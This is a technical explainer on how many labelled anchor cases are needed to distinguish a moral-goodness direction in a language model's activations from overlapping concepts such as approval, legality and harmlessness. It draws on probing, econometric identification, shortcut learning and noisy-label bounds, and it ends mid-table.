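# How Many Anchor Cases Are Needed to Tell Goodness from Similar Concepts in a Model's Activations

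## What does it mean to separate goodness from similar concepts with anchor cases?

At each layer, a language model computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every word or piece of a word. Many human concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. For example, the more positive a film review is, the further its activation seems to lie along one particular direction. A model may have such a direction for moral goodness. To look for it, a researcher can describe situations, label each one good or bad, and search for a direction along which the activations for the good situations lie further than those for the bad ones. An anchor case is a situation whose label the researcher treats as fixed during the search.

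Good acts are usually also legal, popular and harmless, so a direction for legality, approval or harmlessness may fit the labels as well as a direction for goodness does. The number of anchor cases needed to tell these directions apart is a statistical question, and most of the tools for answering it are older than language models.

### Activations, directions and probes

Activations have hundreds or thousands of entries. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses OLMo-2 1B, a small open model whose activations have 2,048 entries, and averages the activations over a sentence to get one vector per text.

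The idea that concepts are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has many good examples, including sentiment and truthfulness, but each holds for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept.

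How a concept is defined can greatly affect whether linear methods find it. Lee and colleagues retell the case of a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear methods recovered which squares held black and which held white stones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers looked for "my stone" and "your stone" instead. The network had a direction for whose stone was on a square, a concept close to the stone's colour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right for goodness too.

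The usual tool for finding a direction is a linear probe. It computes a score from the activation x:

s(x) = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, and b is a constant. If the score is positive, the probe classifies the text as good. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) describes the probe as a flat boundary between positive and negative examples, with w perpendicular to it, so w is the direction. Logistic regression is a common way to fit the weights. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, used a simpler method. They took the difference between a model's average activations over 48 sentences about morally good actions and its average over 48 about bad actions. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning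 from the Language Modeling Loss*, point out that this does not show that the model relies on it.

The most ambitious reason to want a model's own goodness direction is to use it as a goal. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed finding the concept inside an AI that corresponds to a suitable target, finding the general search process the AI uses to plan, and rewiring that search to aim at the concept. Wentworth kept the outline of this idea in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI*, made a similar suggestion for a different kind of AI, which was to give a very high value to whatever activations go with "human flourishing".

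Wentworth and Byrnes both saw the danger of picking a similar concept instead of the intended one. Wentworth wrote that aiming a superintelligence at not quite the right target would be the end of the game. Byrnes imagined locating the concept by recording what is active while someone in a video says the words "human flourishing", then asked how one would know that the activations are not those for "person saying the words". He proposed confirming the concept with further interpretability work, which could include testing candidates on anchor cases. But a commenter on Wentworth's 2025 post argued that many value-laden concepts may be natural for humans and much less so for an AI. If that is true of goodness, there is no direction to find, and more anchor cases will not help.

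### Three rivals and four cases

A rival concept is any concept other than goodness that could also explain the labels, and k is the number of rivals. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) faced several rivals when using prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A component of the model that changes the answer could be responding to the moral content, to the judgment of conduct by any norm, or merely to the word "morally", and prompts of this kind alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. So they wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a moral standard, in some other norm such as prudence or etiquette, or in plain quality. They kept the 227 pairs that five annotators validated and showed them to the models with and without the word "morally". In all 14 models, adding the same direction shifted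 all three kinds of judgment, which makes "good in general" a serious rival to "morally good".

The running example uses three rival concepts that are easier to picture: social approval, legality and harmlessness. Social approval means that the people around approve of the act, and harmlessness means that the act leaves nobody worse off. The scores run from −2 to +2 and are invented for illustration.

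| Case | Goodness | Approval | Legality | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wallet.** A student finds a wallet and returns it with the money inside. | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Robbery.** A man beats a pensioner and takes her savings. | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Hiding place.** A couple hides a family from a government that means to kill them. The law forbids it and the neighbours despise the couple for it. | +2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
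| **Promise.** A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave, and never goes. | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Each case's label is the sign of its goodness score, so the four labels are, in order, good, bad, good and bad. The wallet and the robbery fit all four concepts equally well. The hiding place and the promise are conflict cases, meaning that their label under goodness differs from their label under at least one rival concept. A conflict case may or may not also be a consensus case, a case whose label nearly all informed judges agree on. Few would dispute the label for the hiding place, but someone who thinks that only harm can make an act wrong would dispute the label for the promise.

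Cho and colleagues wrote 68 sentences in which moral value and grammatical correctness vary independently. A kidney donation, for example, appears both in perfect English and with four errors. Human ratings of the two qualities were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.05), but in one model, Qwen2.5 7B, scores for the same sentences along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of up to 0.75. Cases that separate two concepts for their designers may therefore separate them much less well inside the model, where the separation matters.

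### Choosing a direction and estimating one

Suppose a researcher already has k + 1 candidate directions, here four, one for each concept in the table, and wants to know which of them accounts for the labels. The wallet and the robbery eliminate none of them. The hiding place eliminates approval and legality, which both predict "bad", and the promise eliminates harmlessness. Two conflict cases are therefore enough if the labels are right and the candidates score the cases as in the table. The number of cases that separate goodness from a given rival, m, is 1 for approval, 2 for legality and 1 for harmlessness. The total number of anchor cases, n, matters only through its effect on m, and the cases don't need to separate the rivals from each other.

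A researcher may also suspect that the labels reflect a mixture, mostly goodness with some approval in it. The task is then to weigh the named concepts against each other, by fitting

rating = β₀ + β₁·goodness + β₂·approval + β₃·legality + β₄·harmlessness

and comparing the weights. This already asks for more data, since four cases cannot determine five coefficients. But the number of unknowns still grows only with the number of named concepts.

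Free estimation, in which the researcher names no candidates and lets the probe find any direction in the whole space, is far more demanding. With activations of 4,096 entries and four cases, w can change in at least 4,092 independent ways without changing the score of any case. Each added case removes at most one of them. Reblitz-Richardson had 64 training examples for probes with 2,049 parameters, and warned that with so few examples for so many parameters, accuracy may be robust while the direction is noisy. To check stability, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs 200 times, refit the probe each time, and counted a direction as stable if its average cosine with the original exceeded 0.8.

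A stable probe has not necessarily found goodness, because a probe can settle reliably on the wrong concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed, using an image-recognition network, that accuracy is also weak evidence that a probe has found the right concept. With 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept, their probes separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts, because the activations had many more dimensions than there were images. On new images, the average accuracy was 81%. They then trained a second set of probes without any examples of the target concept, using as positives only images that the original probes had mistaken for it, and these still reached 74%.

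*A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, 2026) proves that a linear classifier in d dimensions can fit all n training cases and still have an error rate of order d·ln(n/d)/n on new ones. To guarantee a low error rate in this worst case, n must be much larger than d, which for a language model means many thousands of cases. Fewer may be enough in practice, because real activations vary mostly along a small fraction of the available dimensions, and classifiers that leave a wide margin between the classes do better.

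Probes can detect some things from very few positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, got useful probes for spam and for dishonesty from 1 to 10 positives, along with 1,750 and 340 negatives respectively. But detection is a more forgiving task, because a spam filter that has learned "advertising" instead will do well as long as spam and advertising occur together. For a direction that serves as a goal, the cases where similar concepts differ matter most, so the anchor cases counted below are mainly those needed to choose among named concepts and weigh them.

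### Cosine, score correlation and disagreement rate

How hard it is to tell two concepts apart depends on how close they are, and people often confuse three measures of closeness.

The cosine between two directions w and v is w·v / (|w||v|). It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It depends on the model's geometry and not on which cases are chosen.

The score correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation between the scores that two concepts give to a set of cases. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations over those cases, which records how much they vary along each direction and how they vary together. The scores along w then have variance wᵀΣw, the scores along v have variance vᵀΣv, and their covariance is wᵀΣv. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

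ρ = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

If the activations vary equally in all directions, Σ is a constant times the identity matrix, the constant cancels, and ρ equals the cosine.

That is also the only condition under which the two agree for every pair of directions. If they do agree, the scores along any two perpendicular axes of equal length must be uncorrelated, because the cosine between the axes is 0. The sum and difference of the axes are also perpendicular, so the scores along those must be uncorrelated too. The covariance of those scores is the variance along one original axis minus the variance along the other, so the two variances must be equal.

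When activations vary more along some axes than others, the cosine between two directions can be very different from the correlation between their scores. Suppose activations have variance 9 along one axis and 1 along another. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but their score correlation is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The directions (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have a cosine of 0.8 and a score correlation of 0.

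Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that the activations they studied had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. They trained probes on one kind of true and false statement, tested them on another, and compared how well different measures of closeness predicted the probes' success. The score correlation, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, accounted for 98% of the variation in success, and the plain cosine for 56%. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the test on other models, layers and subjects. The score correlation never accounted for less than 93%, while the plain cosine fell as low as 6%. The score correlation predicts success less closely for directions computed as a simple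 difference of averages, like those of Cho and colleagues.

The disagreement rate, q, is the share of cases whose labels differ between two concepts. It depends only on the sign of each concept's score, not on how strongly the concept applies. In the running example, q is one quarter between goodness and both approval and harmlessness, but the score correlations are 0.58 and 0.73, respectively. Between goodness and legality, q is one half and the correlation is 0.

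If the activations have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and both thresholds are at the average score, the disagreement rate is exactly q = arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 0.8 then means disagreement on about one case in five. Moving the thresholds changes the rate. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) proves that arccos(ρ)/π is a lower limit when only one threshold is off centre. It is an upper limit when the activations vary equally in all directions and both thresholds are equally far out, by a result in *Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (2018).

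Both ρ and q depend on which anchor cases are chosen. With only the wallet and the robbery, every score correlation in the table is 1 and every disagreement rate is 0. Adding the other two cases changes all of these numbers but not the cosines.

The number of anchor cases needed depends on four quantities: the number of rivals k, their closeness to goodness, the strength λ of the regularization (a penalty on large weights when fitting a probe), and the label error rate η (the probability that a case has the wrong label). These quantities matter only if the cases contain conflict. In a diagonal set, where all the candidates vary together as they do in the wallet and the robbery, m is 0 for every rival no matter how large n is.

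## Why can more agreed cases leave the candidates tied?

A researcher who worries about wrong labels will prefer cases that nobody disputes. In the running example, that could mean dropping the hiding place and the promise and using two safer cases instead:

| Case | Goodness | Approval | Legality | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wallet.** As before. | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Robbery.** As before. | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
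| **Rescue.** A swimmer pulls a drowning child out of a river. | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| **Scratch.** A teenager scratches a neighbour's car for fun. | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All four concepts now fit every label. Collecting another 396 cases like these would make some estimates much more precise, but it wouldn't help the researcher tell whether the labels follow goodness, approval, legality or harmlessness.

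### Identification and precision

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, meaning that it would vary less from one sample to the next. It does not solve an identification problem, in which even unlimited data of the same kind would not settle the answer. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated identification from precision by supposing that the researcher already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can provide. Any question still open under that assumption is an identification problem.

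Koopmans's first example is a market for a single good. Each observation is a price and a quantity, the point where a demand line crosses a supply line. Both lines shift for reasons the economist cannot see. He imagines a prankster who adds two-thirds of the true demand equation to one-third of the true supply equation and presents the sum as the demand equation. Both true equations hold at every observation, so the fake does too, and no number of observations would expose it.

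In the second example, rainfall affects supply but not demand. The economist can now find the demand line, because any mixture with the supply equation would include rainfall, which the demand equation does not. If rainfall doesn't affect the crop, the economist can't find the demand line, as in the first example. Conflict cases similarly help distinguish goodness from other concepts, because they change one concept without changing another in the same way.

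Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, explains that larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers can already make but do not allow new kinds of inference. One of Manski's examples closely resembles the problem with agreed cases. Suppose that one explanatory variable is a function of another throughout the population, and a researcher wants to know what happens when the first changes while the second stays fixed. Nobody has observed that combination, so two models can make the same predictions for everything observed but different ones for the missing combination. No test on the existing data can show which model is wrong. The researcher can either judge which is more plausible or collect observations where the two differ.

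### The tie at 4 cases and at 400

Write xᵢⱼ for the score of concept j on case i. When the concepts vary strictly together,

xᵢⱼ = aⱼ·tᵢ

Here tᵢ is how far case i lies towards the good or the bad end, and aⱼ is how strongly concept j responds. In the table above, every aⱼ is 1 and the tᵢ are 1, −2, 2 and −1. The argument also holds if the aⱼ differ, for example if legality scores are always twice the others.

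Now take the regression that weighs the four concepts against each other, and replace each score by aⱼ·tᵢ. It becomes

ratingᵢ = β₀ + (a₁β₁ + a₂β₂ + a₃β₃ + a₄β₄)·tᵢ

The four weights appear only inside the bracket, whose value we can call S. The ratings can determine β₀ and S, but knowing S gives only one equation in four unknowns, so three dimensions of weights remain free. With k rivals, k of the k + 1 dimensions remain free.

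The same argument can be made with a matrix of scores that has one row per case and one column per concept. Every row is a multiple of (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄), so the matrix has rank one, meaning it contains only one independent pattern. Another agreed case adds another multiple of that row, so the rank is still one and does not depend on n.

Suppose that S is 1. All the weight could be on goodness, or all of it on approval, or a quarter on each concept. The weights could also be 5 on goodness and −4 on approval, as for a judge who admires goodness and dislikes popularity. These four sets of weights give identical predictions for every case in the table, but for the hiding place they predict ratings of 2, −1, 0 and 14, respectively.

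Suppose also that the ratings contain random error with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of S is then 1/√(Σt²). With the four cases in the table, Σt² is 10 and the standard error is 0.32. With 400 cases, 100 for each row of scores, Σt² is 1,000 and the standard error is 0.032. The extra cases make the estimate of S ten times more precise but give the researcher no more information about how to divide S among the four concepts.

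Yes-or-no labels lead to the same result. Logistic regression turns the right-hand side of the equation into a probability, but that probability still depends on the weights only through S. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed labels given the weights, therefore does not change along the k free dimensions. Wrong labels do not break the tie either. If 40 of the 400 labels are wrong, all four concepts mispredict the same 40.

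Adding two conflict cases, the hiding place and the promise, to the four agreed cases raises the rank from one to three and leaves one free dimension. That is enough to choose among the four candidates, but not to tell goodness from every mixture of the other three. On all six cases, approval minus legality plus harmlessness gives the same score as goodness. Repeating these cases would not rule out that mixture, so the researcher needs a third conflict case on which the two scores differ.

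### What happens to a Bayesian's beliefs

A Bayesian starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the likelihood of the data under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the prior probabilities are 40% for goodness, 30% for approval, 20% for legality and 10% for harmlessness. The labels of agreed cases are equally likely under all four hypotheses, so these probabilities don't change, whether there are four agreed cases or 400. A single label of "good" for the hiding place, with a 10% chance that the label is wrong, changes them to 72% for goodness, 6% for approval, 4% for legality and 18% for harmlessness.

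Agreed cases alone can raise the probability of goodness if the list also includes a hypothesis that those cases can refute. *Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) gives an example with three hypotheses, two of which give every observation the same probability. The data can shift belief between this pair and the third hypothesis, but the odds within the pair stay at their prior value.

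Something similar could easily happen with anchor cases. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 30% to goodness, 20% to approval and 50% to the idea that the labels merely follow pleasant words. If 400 agreed cases, some of which describe cruel acts in pleasant words, rule out the last idea, goodness rises to 60% and approval to 40%. The odds between them are still 3 to 2, even though the rise to 60% looks like strong support for goodness. San Martín and González think analysts should warn their readers when an estimate has moved in this indirect way.

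*The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that once the part of a model that the data determine is known, the data add nothing to prior knowledge about the rest. In the regression, the determined part is S and β₀. Beliefs about a single weight can still change if the prior links that weight to S. For example, if the prior treats the four weights as independent and centred on zero, finding a large S raises the expected value of each weight. But if their prior distributions are also normal and equally wide, beliefs about the difference between the goodness weight and the approval weight do not change, whatever the ratings are. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, writes that there is "no Bayesian free lunch" in analysing such models, because for some quantities the prior and the posterior are identical.

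### Networks trained on diagonal sets

The term "diagonal" comes from *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021). In a grid of images with colours along one side and shapes along the other, a diagonal set contains only the images on the diagonal, so each colour has its own shape. A network can then classify every training image correctly by colour or shape alone. Scimeca and colleagues wanted to know which cue networks would adopt when all the cues worked equally well.

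They built diagonal sets from two collections of images. The first contains simple figures, with colour, shape, scale and orientation as the cues and three classes to predict. The second contains photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the cues and two classes. They trained a plain feedforward network, a ResNet20 (a common design for image recognition) and a vision transformer on each, and repeated the training ten times from different random starting points.

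Diagonal images cannot show which cue a network uses, so the researchers also tested the networks on off-diagonal ones. In their illustration, a small blue triangle has the size that went with class 1 in training, the shape that went with class 2 and the colour that went with class 3. The class the network chooses shows which cue it uses.

On the simple figures, all three kinds of network relied on colour. Accuracy was close to 100% when the researchers scored the answers by colour. For the feedforward network and the transformer, it fell to about 33%, which is chance, when the answers were scored by any other cue. ResNet20 also learned scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. On the faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. But these cues together did not fully explain how the networks classified the diagonal faces so well, and Scimeca and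 colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled. A researcher looking for goodness should expect the same problem, because a concept missing from the list of candidates can also fit the agreed cases.

The networks' preferences seem to follow simplicity. A network needed about 1,200 parameters to memorize the colour labels, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. So a network trained on tied cues does settle on something, but for reasons that have little to do with what the labels were meant to capture. (For a linear probe, the choice depends on regularization.)

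One could defend this by saying that the simplest explanation is usually the best one. But Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Even if they were, we would need a reason to think that goodness is simpler than its rivals. Approval could well be simpler for a language model, since people express it openly in much of what they write.

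*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) illustrates how little a large number of examples can help. Its 22,500 training images contained two cues, the distribution of scattered pixels and a combination of three symbols, and each was enough to identify the class. After training, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units classified 96% of images correctly from the scatter alone, but only 33% from the symbols alone, which is no better than chance. The same kind of network reached 100% on the symbols when it trained on them alone, so they were not too hard to learn.

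Wolnitza and Dellen then gave 23% of the images a scatter that belonged to the wrong class, while the symbols still matched the label. Accuracy on symbols alone rose from 33% to 85%, with no increase in the number of images. The preference for the simpler cue may not carry over from these small image classifiers to probes on a language model, but the tie between the cues would.

### Is overlap just a small sample under another name?

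Econometricians call overlap between explanatory variables collinearity, and some think their profession worries about it far too much. In an interview that Bryan Caplan quotes in *Goldberger Explains Why My Referee Was Wrong*, Arthur Goldberger remarks that textbooks discuss collinearity at length although it only produces large standard errors. A small sample does the same, but no textbook has a chapter about that. Goldberger blamed the lack of a fancy name and supplied one, "micronumerosity". If he is right, a researcher with overlapping concepts has too few cases and should collect more.

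Goldberger is right as long as the overlap is imperfect. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, gives the relevant formula:

variance of a concept's estimated weight = σ² / [(1 − R²)·Σx²]

Here σ² is the variance of the random error in the ratings, R² is the share of the variation in the concept's scores that the other concepts account for, and Σx² is the sum of the squared deviations of its scores from their average. Σx² grows roughly in proportion to n, so if R² is below 1, a researcher can reach any precision by collecting enough cases. For example, if R² is 0.99 and the random error and spread of scores are the same as before, the standard error of the goodness weight falls from 0.32 with 400 cases to 0.032 with 40,000.

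O'Brien uses the formula to argue that more data help unless the collinearity is perfect. This contradicts a textbook by Johnston, which held that more data are no help if they are "more of the same". In one of O'Brien's hypothetical examples, a variable that shares 95% of its variation with the others has a more reliable weight than one that shares only 20%, because its sample is four times as large and its model fits better.

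If R² is 1, however, the denominator is zero for every n. Goldberger's parody of a textbook chapter, which goes with the interview, defines "perfect micronumerosity" as the case where n = 0. A set of 400 cases in which goodness and approval vary strictly together is no more useful for deciding between them than having no cases at all.

Goldberger could still object that perfect overlap is very rare. Activations have thousands of entries, and two concepts' scores will almost never be exactly proportional over hundreds of real cases. R² will be 0.99 or 0.999 but not 1, so more cases should help. Whether they do depends on the kind of labels the researcher collects.

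### Yes-or-no labels and graded ratings

If a carer steals a frail patient's last hundred pounds and a cashier steals a million from a large bank, both acts are wrong and illegal. Goodness and legality both predict the label "bad" for each theft, so labelling the acts only "good" or "bad" can't separate the two concepts. But many people would call the carer's theft worse, while a court might well give the cashier the longer sentence. Rating how wrong each act is could therefore provide evidence for one concept over the other.

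If every label has the same chance of being wrong, yes-or-no labels provide no information about such differences, because all the candidates predict the same labels and so have the same likelihood. The labels can carry some information only if mistakes are more common for cases close to the line between good and bad, because the pattern of mistakes then depends slightly on the scores.

A simple model shows how slight this is. Suppose that each judge's reaction to a case is the case's true score plus a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A graded rating reports the reaction itself, and a yes-or-no label reports only whether it is positive. For measuring small differences in the score s, the information in a label, as a fraction of the information in a rating, is

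φ(s)² / [Φ(s)·(1 − Φ(s))]

where φ(s) is the height of the bell curve at s and Φ(s) is the area to the left of s. The fraction falls very quickly as cases become clearer:

| Distance of the case from the line | Judges who give the more common label | Labels needed to match one rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 98% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 69 |
| 4 | 99.997% | about 1,800 |

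Yes-or-no labels are nearly as informative as ratings for disputed cases, but they provide almost no information about cases on which everyone agrees. Taking a majority vote loses even more information because it hides the few judges who dissented. A researcher who has already polled many judges can at least keep the share who said "bad", which is a crude rating. For the clearest cases, though, that share will almost always be 100%.

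Graded ratings avoid this problem, but people may rate how angry an act makes them, or how severely the law punishes it, instead of how wrong it is. Averaging over many raters reduces random errors but not a bias that the raters share. If the ratings follow approval, then with enough of them the researcher will become very confident that the labels follow approval. That conclusion accurately describes the ratings, but it would be a mistake to apply it to goodness.

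The concepts' scores must also differ because of the content of the cases. When two concepts overlap almost completely, much of the remaining difference may be noise in how the model represents each of them. The regression will then tend to favour the concept that the model represents with less noise, even if the raters had the other one in mind. More cases would make such a mistake look more certain without correcting it.

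Suppose approval depends only on goodness but flattens at the extremes, so that people condemn a murder hardly more than a vicious assault. A linear regression can then separate the two concepts because their scores are not proportional, but only by assuming that ratings rise in a straight line with the concept behind them. Raters who judged by goodness alone but avoided the ends of the scale would produce the same flattening. In 1992, Manski described this problem, in which one variable is a function of another and only an assumption about the shape of the relationship can separate their effects.

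This last difficulty does not arise for pairs of cases that rank in opposite orders on the two concepts. If the carer's theft is worse in terms of goodness and the cashier's is worse in terms of legality, stretching or squeezing the scale cannot make the two orders agree. Graded ratings of agreed cases are therefore most useful when the set contains many such pairs, the reversals are large compared with the random error in the average rating, and raters agree as firmly about which act is worse as they do that both are wrong.

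## How many conflict cases are enough, given the number of rivals and the label errors?

Suppose a researcher has listed k + 1 candidate concepts, goodness and k rivals, and each predicts "good" or "bad" for every case. One of them is the concept behind the labels. The number of conflict cases needed to identify it depends on how many rivals each case can eliminate and how often the labels are wrong.

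### Confirming goodness when every label is right

The smallest possible number is one. Take this case:

**Leak.** A clerk steals and publishes proof that the town's only factory is poisoning the drinking water. The factory closes, hundreds of people lose their jobs, and the town hates the clerk for it.

If goodness predicts "good" on a case where approval, legality and harmlessness all predict "bad", then a correct label of "good" rules out all three rivals. One case would also be enough to rule out a hundred rivals if goodness differed from all of them on that case.

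A researcher who chooses cases well needs at most k cases to rule out k rivals, because one case is enough to eliminate each rival. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, describe a family of concepts that requires all k. One concept labels every case positive, and each of the others does the same except on a single case of its own. A moral version would consist of goodness and k near-copies that each ignore one kind of wrong, such as "goodness, except that lies to strangers don't count" and "goodness, except that cruelty to insects doesn't count". A case about lying to a stranger eliminates only the first of these, so confirming goodness takes k cases. If the labels follow one of the near-copies instead, a single case of the kind it ignores is enough to identify it, because no other candidate predicts that label.

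Goldman and Kearns imagine a teacher who knows the right concept and picks examples that rule out every other concept in a family. The family's teaching dimension is the number of examples needed for the concept that takes the most. A researcher who wants to confirm that the labels follow goodness is in a similar position, since they know what goodness predicts and can look for cases where the rivals predict something else.

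To choose the cases, the researcher can list which rivals each one eliminates and look for the smallest collection that eliminates them all. Among the first four cases of the running example, that collection was the hiding place and the promise. This is the set cover problem, and Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest teaching sequence is the same problem. It is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every long list. A shortcut is to keep taking the case that eliminates the most remaining rivals. Suppose case A eliminates rivals 1, 2 and 3, case B eliminates 4, 5 and 6, and case C eliminates 2, 3, 4 and 5. The shortcut starts with C and must then add both A and B, although A and B alone would have been enough. But the number of cases it picks never exceeds the minimum by more than a logarithmic factor.

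### Searching when any candidate could be right

The leak case identifies a single concept only if its label is "good". A "bad" label rules out goodness but doesn't distinguish between the three rivals, so a researcher who doesn't favour any of the concepts in advance has to plan for both labels.

With k rivals plus goodness, there are k + 1 candidates, and each needs its own pattern of labels. Since n yes-or-no labels can form 2ⁿ patterns, the researcher needs at least log₂(k + 1) cases, rounded up, which is 2 for three rivals, 4 for ten and 7 for a hundred. The hiding place and the promise reach this minimum for three rivals. Together they identify which of the four candidates is behind the labels, because each predicts a different pair. In that order, goodness predicts good and bad, approval bad and bad, legality bad and good, and harmlessness good and good.

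Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, studies a method that aims for this minimum. At each step it picks the case that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, gets its label, and discards every candidate that predicted the opposite label. If each case splits the candidates in half, about log₂(k + 1) cases are enough. In the blind-spot family, no case splits them in half, and the method can eliminate only one near-copy at a time.

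Nowak shows that for linear classifiers, such as probes, some point in the space always divides the remaining candidates nearly in half, which gives some reason to expect good splits when the candidates are directions. Every candidate changes its prediction between a point far out in activation space and the point opposite, and along a suitable path they change one at a time. If all of them predict "good" at the start, all predict "bad" at the end, so somewhere in between about half predict each.

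But a language model's activations don't fill the whole space. The point that splits the candidates evenly may not be the activation of any text, let alone of a situation that a researcher could describe and a judge could label.

### Crossing seven concepts in eight case types

Engineers face a similar problem when they test how several settings of a machine affect its output. Trying every combination of seven two-way settings takes 128 runs. An orthogonal array is a table that lists a small, balanced subset of these combinations. *Orthogonal Arrays* (Lin and Stufken, 2025) defines an array as having strength 2 if every pair of columns contains each combination of values equally often, and strength 3 if every three columns do.

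Minitab's *What is a Taguchi design (also called an orthogonal array)?* illustrates a standard array, L8, that handles seven settings in eight runs. The array below replaces the settings with goodness and six rivals. "Custom" means the act follows tradition, and "wording" means the description uses pleasant words.

| Type | Goodness | Approval | Legality | Harmlessness | Custom | Politeness | Wording |
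|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| 3 | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 5 | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| 6 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 8 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − |

Goodness agrees with each rival in four of the types and disagrees in the other four. Any two rivals also agree with each other in four types and disagree in four. The leak would fit type 4 if the clerk were courteous and the description pleasant.

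If the labels are always right, types 2, 3 and 5 are enough to tell all seven concepts apart, because no two columns match on all three. The other five types protect against labeling mistakes. With one wrong label among the eight, the right concept has one mismatch and every other concept has at least three, but two wrong labels can produce a tie.

The hard part is writing the cases. Type 5, for example, requires an act that is wrong, popular, illegal, harmless, untraditional and polite, described in unpleasant words. The model also has to score the case as its writer intended, and Cho and colleagues found with morality and grammar that it may not.

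### What random errors cost

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, assume that each label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others, and that η is below one half. At one half, the labels contain no information. When some labels are wrong, a researcher can no longer discard a candidate after one mismatch, because a single wrong label would eliminate the right candidate. Angluin and Laird prove that choosing the candidate with the fewest mismatches is enough, given a large enough sample.

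When goodness is compared with a single rival, only the m conflict cases affect the result. A wrong label on one of these cases matches the rival instead of goodness, so the rival fits the labels at least as well as goodness only if at least half of the m labels are wrong.

The chance of this has a simple upper limit. Take any particular pattern of right and wrong labels in which j of the m are wrong, with j at least m/2. Its probability is ηʲ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ʲ. Turning every wrong label into a right one and every right one into a wrong one gives a pattern with probability ηᵐ⁻ʲ(1 − η)ʲ, which is at least as large because η is below one half. The smaller of two numbers is never larger than the square root of their product, so

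ηʲ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ʲ ≤ √(ηᵐ(1 − η)ᵐ) = (√(η(1 − η)))ᵐ

There are 2ᵐ patterns altogether, so even if all of them counted,

P(rival ties or wins) ≤ (2√(η(1 − η)))ᵐ

*Lecture Notes on Channel Coding* (2016) derives the same bound for a receiver who must identify which of several messages was sent over a noisy channel. Each message is a string of zeros and ones, and m is the number of positions where two messages differ. Each moral concept's predictions form such a string. The Bhattacharyya parameter, 2√(η(1 − η)), is 0 when the labels are always right and 1 when they are coin flips.

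With k rivals, the chance that at least one of them ties or wins is at most the sum of their separate chances. If goodness differs from each rival on at least m cases, that sum is at most k·(2√(η(1 − η)))ᵐ. To keep it below a chosen limit δ, it is enough to have

m = ln(k/δ) / −ln(2√(η(1 − η)))

rounded up. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of conflict cases per rival:

| Label error rate η | 1 rival | 10 rivals | 100 rivals |
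|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 24 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 35 | 61 | 88 |
| 0.4 | 147 | 260 | 373 |

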